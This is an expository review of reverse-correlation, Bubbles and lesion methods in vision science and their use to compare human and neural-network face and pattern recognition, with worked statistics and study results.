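# Bubbles, classification images and lesion methods: from vision science to neural networks

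## Background: three ways to find out what an observer uses

Classification images, Bubbles and lesion studies are experimental methods for finding out what information an observer uses to recognise something, and which parts of the observer the recognition depends on. In this literature, an observer is any person, animal or machine that responds to a stimulus. Vision scientists and neurologists developed the methods on people and animals. Machine-learning researchers now use closely related methods on neural networks, which are programs in which many simple connected units learn a task from examples.

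In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) retrained AlexNet, a network that had first learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, to classify faces as male or female. It classified 89.3 per cent of test faces correctly. If a person and the network both correctly classify a photograph of a woman's face as female, you can't tell from their answers how each reached that conclusion. The person may have used the eyes and the jaw, and the network the hairline or some regularity in the lighting that no person would notice.

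Asking people what they use is little help. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) points out that people are not conscious of the information they select from an image to recognise it. Reading a network's code is not much better, because its millions of weights can be inspected but are not labelled. The remaining option is intervention, which means changing something and seeing how the responses change.

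An experimenter can add noise to an image, making each pixel slightly lighter or darker at random, and then find where the noise correlates with one answer rather than the other. This gives a map of what influences the observer's response, whether or not the response is correct. A second method is to hide parts of the image. The observer is correct more often when the helpful parts are visible, so this gives a map of what helps the observer answer correctly. A third method is to leave the image unchanged and test a damaged observer. In people, the damage usually comes from illness or injury; in a network, the experimenter sets some units to zero. If the observer then fails at a task, that is evidence that the task needs the damaged part.

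### From brain injuries to occlusion maps

The lesion method is the oldest. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and observed which abilities they lost. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who for years had said little more than a single syllable, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke linked damage in the left temporal lobe to trouble understanding speech.

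The use of noise to find out what an observer uses began in hearing research. According to Ahumada's *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (2001), a graduate student in 1965 tape-recorded an experiment on detecting a tone in noise, hoping to find in the sounds what had led listeners to answer yes or no. The tone was so faint that the digitised tapes showed no trace of it. The student narrowed the noise band, played the same tape repeatedly to average out the listeners' inconsistency, and measured only the energy near the tone's frequency. The ratings then corresponded to the recordings. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds and related the listeners' ratings to the energy of every frequency component. In that work and its 1975 sequel, according to *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025), the tone's own frequency had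 the greatest weight, and frequencies above and below it had negative weights, so energy there made listeners less inclined to report a tone.

Ahumada applied the method to vision in 1996, with a test of vernier acuity, the ability to judge whether two lines are aligned. The right-hand line was either level with the left-hand one or one pixel higher. Ahumada himself served as an observer for 1,600 trials. Only the right-hand line moved, so an ideal observer would have attended to that side alone, but his map had weights on both sides. He attributed this to uncertainty about position, since an observer who does not know exactly where the lines are has to compare them.

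*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced the Bubbles technique, which shows a stimulus only through small, randomly placed holes. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) tested pigeons with it and found that they used some of the same facial features as people. Researchers have also combined Bubbles with the lesion method. *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images* (Gosselin, 2017) lists, among other landmark results, the discovery that damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, changes how a person processes the eyes in a face.

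For networks, the usual starting point is Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference version 2014). They wanted to know whether a network that names the object in a photograph locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". The paper also includes an ablation study, machine learning's term for a lesion experiment, of what the network's layers contribute.

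Researchers have also applied the noise method to neural networks, using more trials than any human observer could complete. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) reports maps for telling one digit from another that took about 10 million trials. Craig Abbey, who studies how observers read medical images, says in SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* that his laboratory usually runs at least 2,000 trials with human observers.

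### The linear observer model

Most of these experiments use a two-choice task. In the yes–no version, a signal is either present or absent, and the observer says which. Answering "yes" is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Answering "no" is a miss if the signal is present and a correct rejection if it is absent. Hits have to be considered together with false alarms, because an observer who always answers "yes" gets a hit every time the signal is present.

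How readily an observer says "yes" depends on the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the observer requires. Suppose an observer scores 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms, then adopts a stricter criterion and scores 50 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms. If half the trials contain a signal, accuracy falls from 84 to 74 per cent, but sensitivity stays at about 2 because only the criterion has changed. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence on signal trials and on no-signal trials, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

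The linear observer model puts these pieces together. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, who call it the linear amplifier model, describe an observer with a template, that is, a set of weights, one for each pixel. The observer multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, adds some internal noise and compares the total with the criterion:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ + *z*; answer "yes" if *s* ≥ *c*, otherwise "no".

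Here the *x*'s are the pixel values, measured from the background grey, the *w*'s are the template, *z* is the internal noise, drawn afresh on every trial, and *c* is the criterion. Abbey's SPIE article illustrates the idea of a template with ten pairs of noisy images. Readers pick the image in each pair that has a faint blob at its centre. A model that chooses the image with the brighter centre gets six right, while most people get many or all of them right. People probably judge the contrast between the centre and its surroundings, which is equivalent to using a template with positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them.

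The model includes internal noise because people sometimes classify the same image differently on different occasions. Experimenters measure internal noise by showing exactly the same noisy images twice and counting how often the two answers agree. Ahumada treats the internal noise as random variation in the criterion and notes that adding it to the sum instead makes no difference. A trained network usually has no internal noise, since the same image produces the same output every time.

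The model is an approximation. Barth, Beard and Ahumada, in *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, rejected it for the vernier task even after fitting it to each observer individually. The early hearing experiments had already given different weights for trials with and without a tone, which a single template cannot produce. Deep networks are not linear either. Murray and Gold defend the model as a first description that accounts for many aspects of human performance, and as a case simple enough to prove what a method recovers. The second reason seems stronger here, because a method whose result is hard to interpret for a linear observer is unlikely to be easier to interpret for a complicated one.

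In a network, the class score corresponds to the sum *s*. The last layer computes a raw number, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts these to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Researchers use "score" for either quantity, and the two can behave differently. Raw scores of 2 for "female" and 0 for "male" give "female" a probability of 0.88. If covering part of the photograph raises the raw score for "male" to 2, the probability of "female" falls to 0.5, even though its raw score is still 2. Both kinds of score are graded, so an experimenter can measure a drop in the score on a single photograph. A person's key press gives only one of two answers, so experiments with people need many trials. Bonnar and colleagues analysed 500 from each participant in their Bubbles experiment.

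### Influence, usefulness and necessity

Murray and Gold distinguish the regions that influence a response in any way from those that help to make it correct. A three-pixel image shows the difference. Stimulus A has the values (1, 0, 1) and stimulus B the values (−1, 0, −1), where 0 is the background grey. An observer with no internal noise multiplies the pixel values by the template (1, 1, 0), adds the results, and answers "A" if the sum is 0 or more. When the whole image is visible, the sum is 1 for A and −1 for B, so the observer is always right.

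| | Differs between A and B | Weight in the template | Can noise here change the answer? | Accuracy with only this pixel visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | yes | 1 | yes | 100% |
| Pixel 2 | no | 1 | yes | 50% |
| Pixel 3 | yes | 0 | no | 50% |

Pixel 2 doesn't help distinguish A from B, but noise of −1.5 there lowers the sum for A from 1 to −0.5 and makes the answer wrong. Pixel 3 would distinguish them well, but this observer ignores it. An experiment with noise therefore identifies pixels 1 and 2, while an experiment with holes identifies only pixel 1.

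Real observers also use many things that, like the second pixel, are irrelevant to the task. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, cite experiments in which people's answers depended on irrelevant landmarks, illusory contours, places they had no reason to attend to, and the moments before and after the stimulus. Whether a region is useful depends on the observer as well as on the image. In the vernier task, the fixed line is useless to a linear observer, but it helps a person who is unsure where the lines are, because it gives them a reference point for judging the position of the other line.

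Lesions test whether an internal part is necessary. Suppose the three-pixel observer computes its sum in two separate units and answers according to the sign of their average. Silencing one unit halves the average but keeps its sign, so every answer stays the same. Neither unit is necessary, although each supplies half of the decision. A part can also be necessary for an ability without being specific to it. Cutting the optic nerves abolishes face recognition, for example, but also all other vision. To avoid mistaking necessity for specialization, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which each of two lesions impairs an ability that the other spares.

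### Equal accuracy, different information

Two observers can score the same for different reasons. For a linear observer, this follows from a result in Ahumada. Efficiency is the squared ratio of an observer's sensitivity to that of an ideal observer. It equals the squared correlation between the observer's template and the ideal one, multiplied by the share of the decision's variance that comes from noise in the image rather than from internal noise. An observer with an efficiency of one half could have a perfect template and internal noise that accounts for half the decision's variance, or no internal noise and a template that correlates at 0.71 with the ideal.

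Two observers can also perform equally well with templates that do not overlap. Suppose the left and right eyes in a face are equally informative, and one observer uses only the left while another uses only the right. Each template correlates at 0.71 with the ideal template, which uses both eyes, but the two templates have zero correlation with each other. With the same criterion and no internal noise, the observers have identical hit and false-alarm rates. On clear photographs, where both are nearly always right, they would also agree on nearly every trial.

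Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, give a less artificial case in which a person and a network both label a picture "horse", but the network has learned to detect a watermark that happened to appear on the horse pictures in its training set. People also differ from one another. In the same study, 14 participants rated how closely random faces resembled four colleagues they knew, and the best computer models predicted a participant's ratings better than the other participants' ratings did.

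Graded judgements are a stricter test than right and wrong answers, but they can still fail to distinguish very different networks. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared how well six networks with the same architecture but different training predicted people's rankings of pairs of faces by dissimilarity. On randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, no network did significantly better than any other. When the researchers instead searched for pairs on which the networks' predictions conflicted, two of the six did worse than the rest. Random images are sometimes enough to reveal a difference, since a network trained to identify people from real photographs did better than the other five on random photorealistic faces. But a tie alone does not show whether the networks are alike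 or the images failed to reveal their differences.

Song and colleagues used the noise method to study how people and neural networks classify faces, like the woman's in the photograph, by gender. They added random patterns to a face midway between the average male and the average female, and had 16 people each classify 1,000 of the resulting images. The map from people's answers correlated at 0.73 with the map for VGG-Face, a network trained to identify individuals before it was retrained on gender, but at −0.04 with the map for AlexNet. The networks also differed in accuracy, which complicates the comparison, but AlexNet still reached 89.3 per cent, against 98.6 per cent for VGG-Face, with a map unrelated to the human one. The difference in architecture is unlikely to explain the result, because a third network, with VGG-Face's architecture but AlexNet's early training on objects, also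 produced a map largely unlike people's.

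## Estimating a template by adding noise to the image

Song and colleagues' noise method is a form of reverse correlation, in which an experimenter varies a stimulus at random and relates the variations to the responses. The resulting map is called a classification image. For a linear observer, it is an estimate of the template, up to an overall scale.

### The procedure

The experimenter chooses two signals, X and Y, such as photographs of two faces. On each trial, a computer picks one at random and adds Gaussian white noise, which changes each pixel by an amount drawn independently from the same bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero. The observer answers "X" or "Y", and the computer stores the answer with that trial's noise. The noise covers the whole image, including places where X and Y are identical, such as the illusory edges of a square, because observers may use those places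 too.

The signals have to be faint enough for the observer to make mistakes. Conrey and Gold (2009), in *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, used a staircase, a rule that lowers the signal's contrast after two correct answers in a row and raises it after an error. The staircase settles near 71 per cent correct, where a pair of answers is correct half the time. Ahumada and his colleague Bettina Beard aimed for about 75 per cent. Ahumada calls this a compromise, because errors improve the map but an observer who finds the task too hard may not keep a stable template. If an observer is doing very well, adding noise is a better way to get more errors than shortening the display. Under the linear model, a shorter display can lower accuracy only by making the template worse or the internal noise larger.

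After the last trial the experimenter sorts the noise fields by signal and response and averages each of the four groups pixel by pixel. The signals themselves stay out of the averages, which would otherwise contain a picture of X or Y whatever the observer did. If N_SR is the average noise on trials with signal S and response R, the classification image is

*C* = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY).

The first bracket contains the noise from trials on which the observer answered "X", and the second contains the noise from trials with the answer "Y". A pixel in *C* is positive if extra light there was correlated with the answer "X".

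### Why the map is proportional to the template

Take a linear observer and scale the template to unit length, so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. Call the scaled template *T*. Any noise field *n* then splits into two parts:

*n* = *uT* + *r*, where *u* = *T*₁*n*₁ + *T*₂*n*₂ + … + *T*ₘ*n*ₘ.

The number *u* measures how much the noise resembles the template. The remainder *r* adds nothing to the observer's sum, because its products with the template's weights cancel, so the answer depends only on the signal, *u*, the internal noise and the criterion. In Gaussian white noise, *u* and *r* are statistically independent, so sorting the trials by answer selects high or low values of *u* but leaves the distribution of *r* unchanged. Over many trials *r* averages out to zero in every group, leaving the template multiplied by the group's average *u*. That average is positive for the answer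 "X" and negative for "Y", and the subtraction in *C* gives all four contributions the same sign.

Ahumada derives how large each average is. Measure the noise in units of its own standard deviation, and let *p* be the proportion of a signal's trials that received a given answer. The average *u* for those trials has the size *aφ*/*p*. Here *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that cuts off a tail of area *p*, and *a*² is the share of the decision's variance that comes from noise in the image. For an observer who is 75 per cent correct on both signals, and whose internal noise accounts for half the variance, the values are:

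| Signal | Answer | Share of that signal's trials | Average *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | "X" | 75% | +0.30 |
| X | "Y" | 25% | −0.90 |
| Y | "X" | 25% | +0.90 |
| Y | "Y" | 75% | −0.30 |

The average noise on an error trial resembles the template three times as strongly as on a correct trial, because the noise had to overcome the signal to cause the error. Ahumada had already noticed that the error images looked clearer in his earliest visual maps. An observer who is nearly always right makes few errors. By the same formula, an observer who is right 99 per cent of the time needs about 7.5 times as many trials as one who is right 75 per cent of the time to produce an equally precise map.

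The formula for *C* gives both signals equal weight. Ahumada chose this rule arbitrarily in 1996 and later showed that it is close to optimal when the signals are equally frequent and equally hard. Otherwise, a weighted sum is a better estimate, and Murray, Bennett and Sekuler independently derived the same weights. For each signal, the experimenter subtracts one average from the other as before, then multiplies the difference by *φ* and the number of trials with that signal. If the observer errs on 10 per cent of X trials and 40 per cent of Y trials, *φ* is 0.18 for X and 0.39 for Y, so the harder signal gets about twice the weight. To combine several observers, the experimenter also multiplies each observer's map by their *a*, which gives more weight to observers with less internal noise.

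### How many trials a map needs

The number of trials needed is easiest to work out for an experiment without a signal. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023) describes one in which people looked for a letter S in images that contained only noise. After 20,000 trials per person, each participant's map showed an S.

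With no signal there are only two averages, and *C* is the average noise on "X" trials minus the average noise on "Y" trials. Suppose the noise at each pixel and the internal noise *z* both have a standard deviation of 1, and the observer answers "X" whenever *u* + *z* is positive. The sum *u* + *z* has a standard deviation of √2, and on "X" trials it averages √2 × 0.80, or 1.13. Since *u* and *z* vary equally, half of that comes from *u*. So *u* averages 0.56 on "X" trials and −0.56 on "Y" trials, and the expected difference at pixel *i* is 1.13*T*ᵢ. Each average uses about half of the *N* trials and has a variance of 2/*N*, so their difference has a variance of 4/*N* and a standard error of 2/√*N*.

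Now suppose the template covers a 64 by 64 image evenly, with a weight of 1/64 at each of the 4,096 pixels. The expected value at a pixel is 1.13/64, or 0.0176. For this to be five standard errors above zero, it has to equal 10/√*N*, which takes about 320,000 trials. That threshold is strict but sensible, because testing 4,096 pixels gives many chances of a false positive. At one trial every two seconds, a person would need almost 180 hours.

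An observer with an even template needs about 79 trials for each pixel it uses. One who used only 64 of the 4,096 pixels would have a weight of 1/8 at each and would need about 5,000 trials. An observer without internal noise, such as a typical trained network, would need half as many trials, whether it used 64 pixels or all 4,096.

Most experiments with people take thousands or tens of thousands of trials, so researchers look for ways to estimate fewer quantities. The simplest way is to use coarser noise. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin added noise to an 8 by 8 grid and ran 4,000 trials per person. They needed 15,000 in a second task, where the stimuli had more pixels. Noise can also vary along some other dimension of the image, such as orientation. In one condition of *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*,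 Neri (2015) made the noise out of 12 striped patches at different orientations, each with a random contrast. He had only 12 weights to estimate, compared with 4,225 in the condition where every pixel had its own random value.

Smoothing the finished map has a similar effect. If neighbouring weights are alike, averaging the map over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the standard error to a quarter and the number of trials needed from 320,000 to 20,000. But the same averaging erases a template made of fine light and dark stripes. Roop and colleagues note more generally that smoothing a map means assuming the observer does not use fine detail.

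Low-pass noise, which changes gradually across the image, puts most of the variation into coarse patterns from the start. But because neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, a pixel with no weight correlates with the answer if its neighbour has one, and the raw average is a blurred copy of the template. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* corrects for this by multiplying each noise field by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix before averaging. This correction amplifies the fine patterns in which the noise had little power, along with their estimation error. For this reason, the maps from some conditions in *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* remained visibly more variable, even after smoothing.

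People may also change their strategy to suit the noise. Conrey and Gold had four observers judge the orientation of striped patches and identify simple solid objects. Efficiency on the patches averaged about 13 per cent in one kind of low-pass noise and 5.5 per cent in white noise; for the objects it averaged 8.4 and 4.1 per cent. The classification images suggested that observers weighted the image differently in the two kinds of noise. A precise map made with low-pass noise may therefore be a poor guide to what the same person does in white noise or without noise.

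Regression offers a more flexible way to save trials. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews work that treats the map as a generalised linear model, a regression that predicts the probability of each answer:

P("X") = Φ(*b* + *d* + *β*₁*n*₁ + … + *β*ₘ*n*ₘ),

where Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, *b* reflects the criterion, *d* depends on which signal was present, and the *β*'s are the map. For a linear observer with Gaussian internal noise this equation is exactly right, and each *β* equals the template's weight at that pixel divided by the standard deviation of the internal noise. The gain comes from adding a prior, an assumption about which maps are plausible before the data come in. A sparse prior favours maps that a few basic patterns can describe. According to Roop and colleagues, Mineault and colleagues reached equally good maps with about 80 per cent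 fewer trials by using one.

Roop and colleagues use compressive sensing, which makes the same assumption but needs a simpler calculation. They write each noise image as a sum of cosine waves, subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average for each wave, set all but the largest differences to zero, and convert the result back into an image. In their simulations, this gave better maps from fewer trials than ordinary reverse correlation. But the researchers chose the template they simulated, and nobody knows beforehand whether a few cosine waves are enough to describe a real observer's template.

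### Measuring internal noise by repeating trials

The trial counts above depend on how much internal noise the observer has. Experimenters call the method of measuring it with repeated images a double pass. An observer without internal noise always agrees with itself. If internal noise decided everything, an observer with no preference for either answer would agree half the time. Between these extremes, for an unbiased linear observer and no signal,

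agreement = ½ + arcsin(*a*²)/π.

In the worked example *a*² is ½, so the observer would give the same answer to two-thirds of the repeated images. A preference for one answer raises agreement even if the observer ignores the image. Someone who says "yes" at random on 90 per cent of trials would give the same answer to 82 per cent of the repeated images. Ahumada gives equations that use the hit and false-alarm rates to correct for this.

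A double pass can also show that an observer is not linear. In data that Ahumada analyses, one person tried to detect a Gabor patch, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges, with a frequency of 2 cycles per degree of visual angle. The person made errors on 24 per cent of trials with the patch and 24 per cent of trials without it. A linear observer with equal error rates should be equally consistent on both kinds of trial, but this person's answers agreed on 76.1 per cent of 1,473 repeated pairs with a patch and 71.8 per cent of 1,477 pairs without one. The corresponding estimates of *a*² were 0.56 and 0.39, a significant difference.

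The same data also ruled out the simpler explanation that this person used a perfect template and made errors only because they were noisy. A perfect template would produce that many errors only if *a*² were 0.19, and the person was far too consistent for that.

### Upright and inverted faces

People recognise upside-down faces much less well than upright ones. A common explanation is that they process an upright face as a configuration, using the relations between its parts, but process an inverted face part by part. Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004), in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*, used classification images to look for this change in strategy.

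Seven observers had to tell apart two female faces or two male faces, either upright or inverted. On each trial they saw one face in white noise for half a second, then clicked on one of two clear pictures. The researchers set the contrast so that observers were right about 71 per cent of the time, and based each map on 10,000 trials. This gave nine pairs of upright and inverted maps. By the calculation above, estimating a template spread evenly over the 128 by 128 pixel images would take more than a million trials. Here 10,000 could be enough because the observers' weights were concentrated in a small area.

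People needed 53 per cent more contrast to reach the same accuracy with inverted faces as with upright ones. The region around the eyes and eyebrows made up 12.6 per cent of the image but held 75.4 per cent of the significant pixels for upright faces and 76.8 per cent for inverted ones. The number of significant pixels did not differ consistently between the two. The ideal template for this task is one face minus the other, and the maps' correlation with it was on average 1.72 times higher for upright faces. Sekuler and colleagues concluded that people use the same regions in both cases but extract the information less efficiently from an inverted face.

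The finding about location is stronger than the one about correlation. A lower correlation can result from a worse template or from more internal noise, which makes any map from a fixed number of trials less precise. If internal noise alone made observers need 53 per cent more contrast for inverted faces, it could make the upright correlations up to about 1.5 times higher, which is most of the measured difference. The choice of faces also matters, because each pair differed mainly around the eyes and eyebrows. Observers saw the same two faces thousands of times, so looking there was the best strategy whether the faces were upright or inverted.

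A classification image also cannot show a relation between parts, such as the eyes mattering only in combination with the mouth. Sekuler and colleagues tested for such relations indirectly. They used each map to predict how efficient the observer would be if the map fully described the observer's strategy, then compared the prediction with the observer's actual efficiency. The two correlated well (*r*² = 0.76). Actual efficiency was slightly but consistently higher, so non-linear processing was helping, by a similar amount for upright and inverted faces. This is evidence against a large configural contribution that inversion removes, at least in this task, though different non-linear processes could have contributed similar amounts in the two cases. Sekuler and colleagues left open whether their account extends to the standard demonstrations of configural processing, such as the Thatcher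 illusion, in which a face with inverted eyes and mouth looks grotesque only when upright.

### When the observer is not linear

A non-linear observer can produce a clear map that matches no template it uses, or no map at all. For the person who detected the Gabor patch, the maps from trials with and without the patch both resembled it when its stripes were coarse, at 2 cycles per degree. With fine stripes, at 16 cycles per degree, the map from trials with the patch still resembled it, but the trials without the patch produced no map, even after the person had completed 8,000 trials. Ahumada attributes this to uncertainty about the position or phase of the stripes.

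Someone who does not know exactly where the stripes will be has to accept a match anywhere nearby. On trials without a patch, false alarms therefore come from chance stripes in slightly different places. At 16 cycles per degree, a shift of half a cycle is only about 2 minutes of arc (a thirtieth of a degree), but it lines up the light stripes of one trial with the dark stripes of another, so the average is blank. At 2 cycles per degree, half a cycle is 15 minutes of arc, and the same uncertainty hardly matters. When a patch is present, it fixes the position, because noise that strengthens or weakens its stripes has the most effect on the answer. Tjan and Nandy used this to develop a method for tasks with spatial uncertainty. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes the signal as a clamp, with the experimenter analysing the noise that hid it on trials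 with a wrong answer.

Using several templates for the same answer has a related effect. Gold and colleagues demonstrated this with a white square in one of four positions (top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right). Observers had to say only whether the square was at the top or the bottom. They could use one broad template that covers both top positions, or a separate template for each position. An ideal observer uses separate templates. It computes how likely the image is under each of the four possibilities, adds the two likelihoods for "top" and the two for "bottom", and compares the sums. Likelihood grows exponentially with the match between image and template, so the likelihood for the square's actual position dominates its sum, and noise at that position has the most influence.

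Pooled over all trials, both strategies give equal weight to left and right, so *C* cannot distinguish them. Computing a separate map for each position of the square reveals the difference. With a single template, noise at the square's position and noise beside it have equal influence, a ratio of 1. For the four people tested, the ratio was about 2.5, almost the same as for a simulated observer with several templates. People's answers matched the multiple-template model on 113 of the 135 trials where the two models strongly predicted opposite answers. In a second task, with striped patterns, a single template again could not explain the maps, but the ideal version of the multiple-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the competing model and fitted the maps poorly. In *GRIFT*, Ross models an observer's answers from the start as a combination of several feature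 detectors.

Some strategies leave no trace in any average. Imagine an observer who answers "yes" whenever two neighbouring pixels are both lighter or both darker than the background. On "yes" trials each pixel is light as often as it is dark, so the average noise is zero at both and the classification image is empty. The product of the two values, however, averages +0.64 on "yes" trials and −0.64 on "no" trials. Second-order analysis looks for such relations. It repeats the subtraction in *C* with covariances in place of averages:

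*C*₂ = (cov_XX + cov_YX) − (cov_XY + cov_YY).

Each entry of *C*₂ corresponds to a pair of pixels and is positive if the two tended to vary together when the observer answered "X". For a linear observer with equal error rates, every entry is zero apart from chance variation, so any reliable structure in *C*₂ is evidence that the observer combines pixels non-linearly.

This method needs an entry for every pair, and a 64 by 64 image has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels, far too many to estimate from human data. Neri's 12 orientations make only 66 pairs. When the suspected non-linearity is uncertainty about position, researchers can avoid the pairs by measuring features of the noise that don't depend on position. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* computes classification images from the power spectrum of the noise, which records how strong the stripes of each width and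 orientation are but not where they lie. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* likewise measures the energy in every image at 15 stripe widths and 19 orientations, and relates those 285 values to people's answers. Chance stripes in different positions cancel when pixels are averaged, but their energy still adds up. The resulting map shows what kind of pattern an observer responds to, but not where in the image it has to be.

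An observer can pass the tests for linearity without being linear. Neri collected nearly 270,000 trials from 15 people who detected a vertical Gabor patch or distinguished it from a horizontal one. He encouraged them to use a template, partly by showing the target above and below the test area on every trial. He added noise to pixels, vertical bars, orientations or stripe widths. Within each kind of noise, people looked linear because the maps from displays with and without the target agreed and the second-order maps were flat. But no single template followed by a decision rule could reproduce the results for all the kinds of noise together. To fit them, he had to add gain control, which raises or lowers the response to a pattern depending on what else is in the image.

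## Finding useful regions with Bubbles, and what the result means

A classification image includes regions that influence an observer's answers without helping with the task. An experimenter using Bubbles finds only the helpful regions by covering the picture with a mask that has holes in it and relating the positions of the holes to correct answers.

### The procedure

Bonnar and colleagues used Bubbles to compare three judgements about the same faces: who the person was, whether the person was male or female, and whether the expression was happy or neutral. The photographs showed five men and five women, each with both expressions, and had matching hairstyles, lighting and orientation. Forty-five students first studied printed copies until they identified every face correctly twice in a row. Fifteen of them then did each task.

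To make the picture for each trial, the computer first split a face into six frequency bands, which are versions of the face that each contain detail of a certain fineness. The unit of fineness is cycles per face, the number of alternations between light and dark that fit across the face. The bands went from 2.81 cycles per face, which shows only broad patches of light and shade, to 90, which captures fine outlines, and each was twice as fine as the one before. The coarsest band stayed fully visible as a background because an earlier study had found nothing in it that identifies a face.

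The computer then covered each of the other five bands with its own mid-grey mask. Each mask had Gaussian holes, clear at the centre and fading gradually into the grey. The holes were larger in the coarser bands, so that each one always showed about three cycles of detail. On a picture 5.72 degrees wide, their standard deviations ranged from 2.15 degrees in the coarsest band to 0.13 in the finest. Finer bands had more holes, which kept the average visible area the same across bands. The computer then added the bands back together. A participant might see the sharp outline of one eye, a blurred mouth and very little else.

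A hole in an ordinary photograph shows coarse and fine detail together. By sampling each spatial-frequency band separately, the experimenter can tell whether an observer used the outline of an eye or only the dark patch it makes.

The computer adjusted the number of holes to keep participants at 75 per cent correct. Participants received no feedback, and the researchers analysed only the second half of each person's 1,000 trials, when the faces and the procedure were familiar. For each band, the Bubbles image is

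*B* = (sum of the masks on correct trials) ÷ (sum of the masks on all trials),

with a separate division at every point. A mask has the value 1 where the face is fully visible and 0 where the grey hides it, so *B* is the proportion of correct answers when a given point was visible. If it made no difference which parts of the face were visible, the map would be 0.75 everywhere. Bonnar and colleagues averaged the maps within each task and kept the points that were significantly above that level (*p* < 0.01).

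### What people used to judge faces

Participants needed an average of 33 holes to identify a face, 20 to tell whether it was male or female, and 15 to judge its expression. These numbers are a poor guide to how much of the face each judgement requires, because guessing helps more with two possible answers than with ten. Suppose that people either recognise what they see or guess. With two answers, they can reach 75 per cent correct by recognising half the faces, and a third of their correct answers are then lucky guesses. With ten names, they have to recognise 72 per cent, and less than 4 per cent of their correct answers are lucky guesses. The 75 per cent criterion is therefore stricter for identity, and lucky guesses add more noise to the maps for sex and expression.

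The regions differed between the tasks:

| Judgement | Main features | Used in the finest band | Most used detail (cycles per face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | both eyes and mouth at every scale; chin | eyes, mouth and chin | 11.25–22.5 |
| Male or female | one eye; mouth in the coarser bands only | the eye on the left of the picture | 5.62–22.5 |
| Happy or neutral | mouth at every scale; eyes hardly at all | mouth | 5.62–11.25 |

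For all three groups, the nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth. The groups saw the same faces through the same kind of mask, so the differences between them must come mainly from the judgements they were making. This comparison between tasks is the most secure part of the result, because it doesn't depend on whether people look at masked faces the way they look at whole ones.

Bonnar and colleagues tested whether people had simply used the places where the photographs differed most. They gave the same tasks to an ideal observer, a program that compared each masked face with stored pictures seen through the same holes and chose the answer for the best match. They kept its number of holes at the human average and added white noise to bring it down to 75 per cent correct. The program's maps agreed only partly with the human ones, so people were not just using the largest differences in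 the photographs.

In *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior*, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) found that pigeons, like the students, used different features to tell happy faces from neutral ones than to tell men from women.

### What the map recovers from a linear observer

Bonnar and colleagues ran their experiment before anyone had worked out how a Bubbles image relates to an observer's template. Murray and Gold later worked this out for the linear observer.

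Suppose the observer has the template *T* and has to tell signal *X* from signal *Y*. The mask multiplies each pixel by a number *m* between 0 and 1. Since pixel values are measured from the background grey, a fully hidden pixel contributes nothing, and when *X* is present the observer's sum is

*s* = *T*₁*X*₁*m*₁ + *T*₂*X*₂*m*₂ + … + *z*.

An observer who looked at the mask itself and gave each point the weight *TX* would compute the same sum, so the reasoning used for added noise also applies to the mask. On trials with *X*, the observer is correct when the sum is high, so the average mask on correct trials is higher where *TX* is positive. On trials with *Y*, the observer is correct when the sum is low, so the average mask on correct trials is higher where *TY* is negative. Combining the correct trials of both kinds gives *TX* − *TY*, or *T*(*X* − *Y*). The difference *X* − *Y* is the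 ideal template for telling the signals apart in white noise, so a Bubbles image is the observer's template multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the ideal one.

With holes larger than a pixel, the full result is

*B* = *u* + *v* · *b* ∗ *b* ∗ [*T* ∘ (*X* − *Y*)],

where ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel, *b* is the shape of a hole and *b* ∗ means blurring by that shape. The constants *u* and *v* depend on the observer's accuracy and internal noise. The derivation assumes that the observer has no preference for either answer, that the sum varies equally for both signals, and that no single pixel has much influence.

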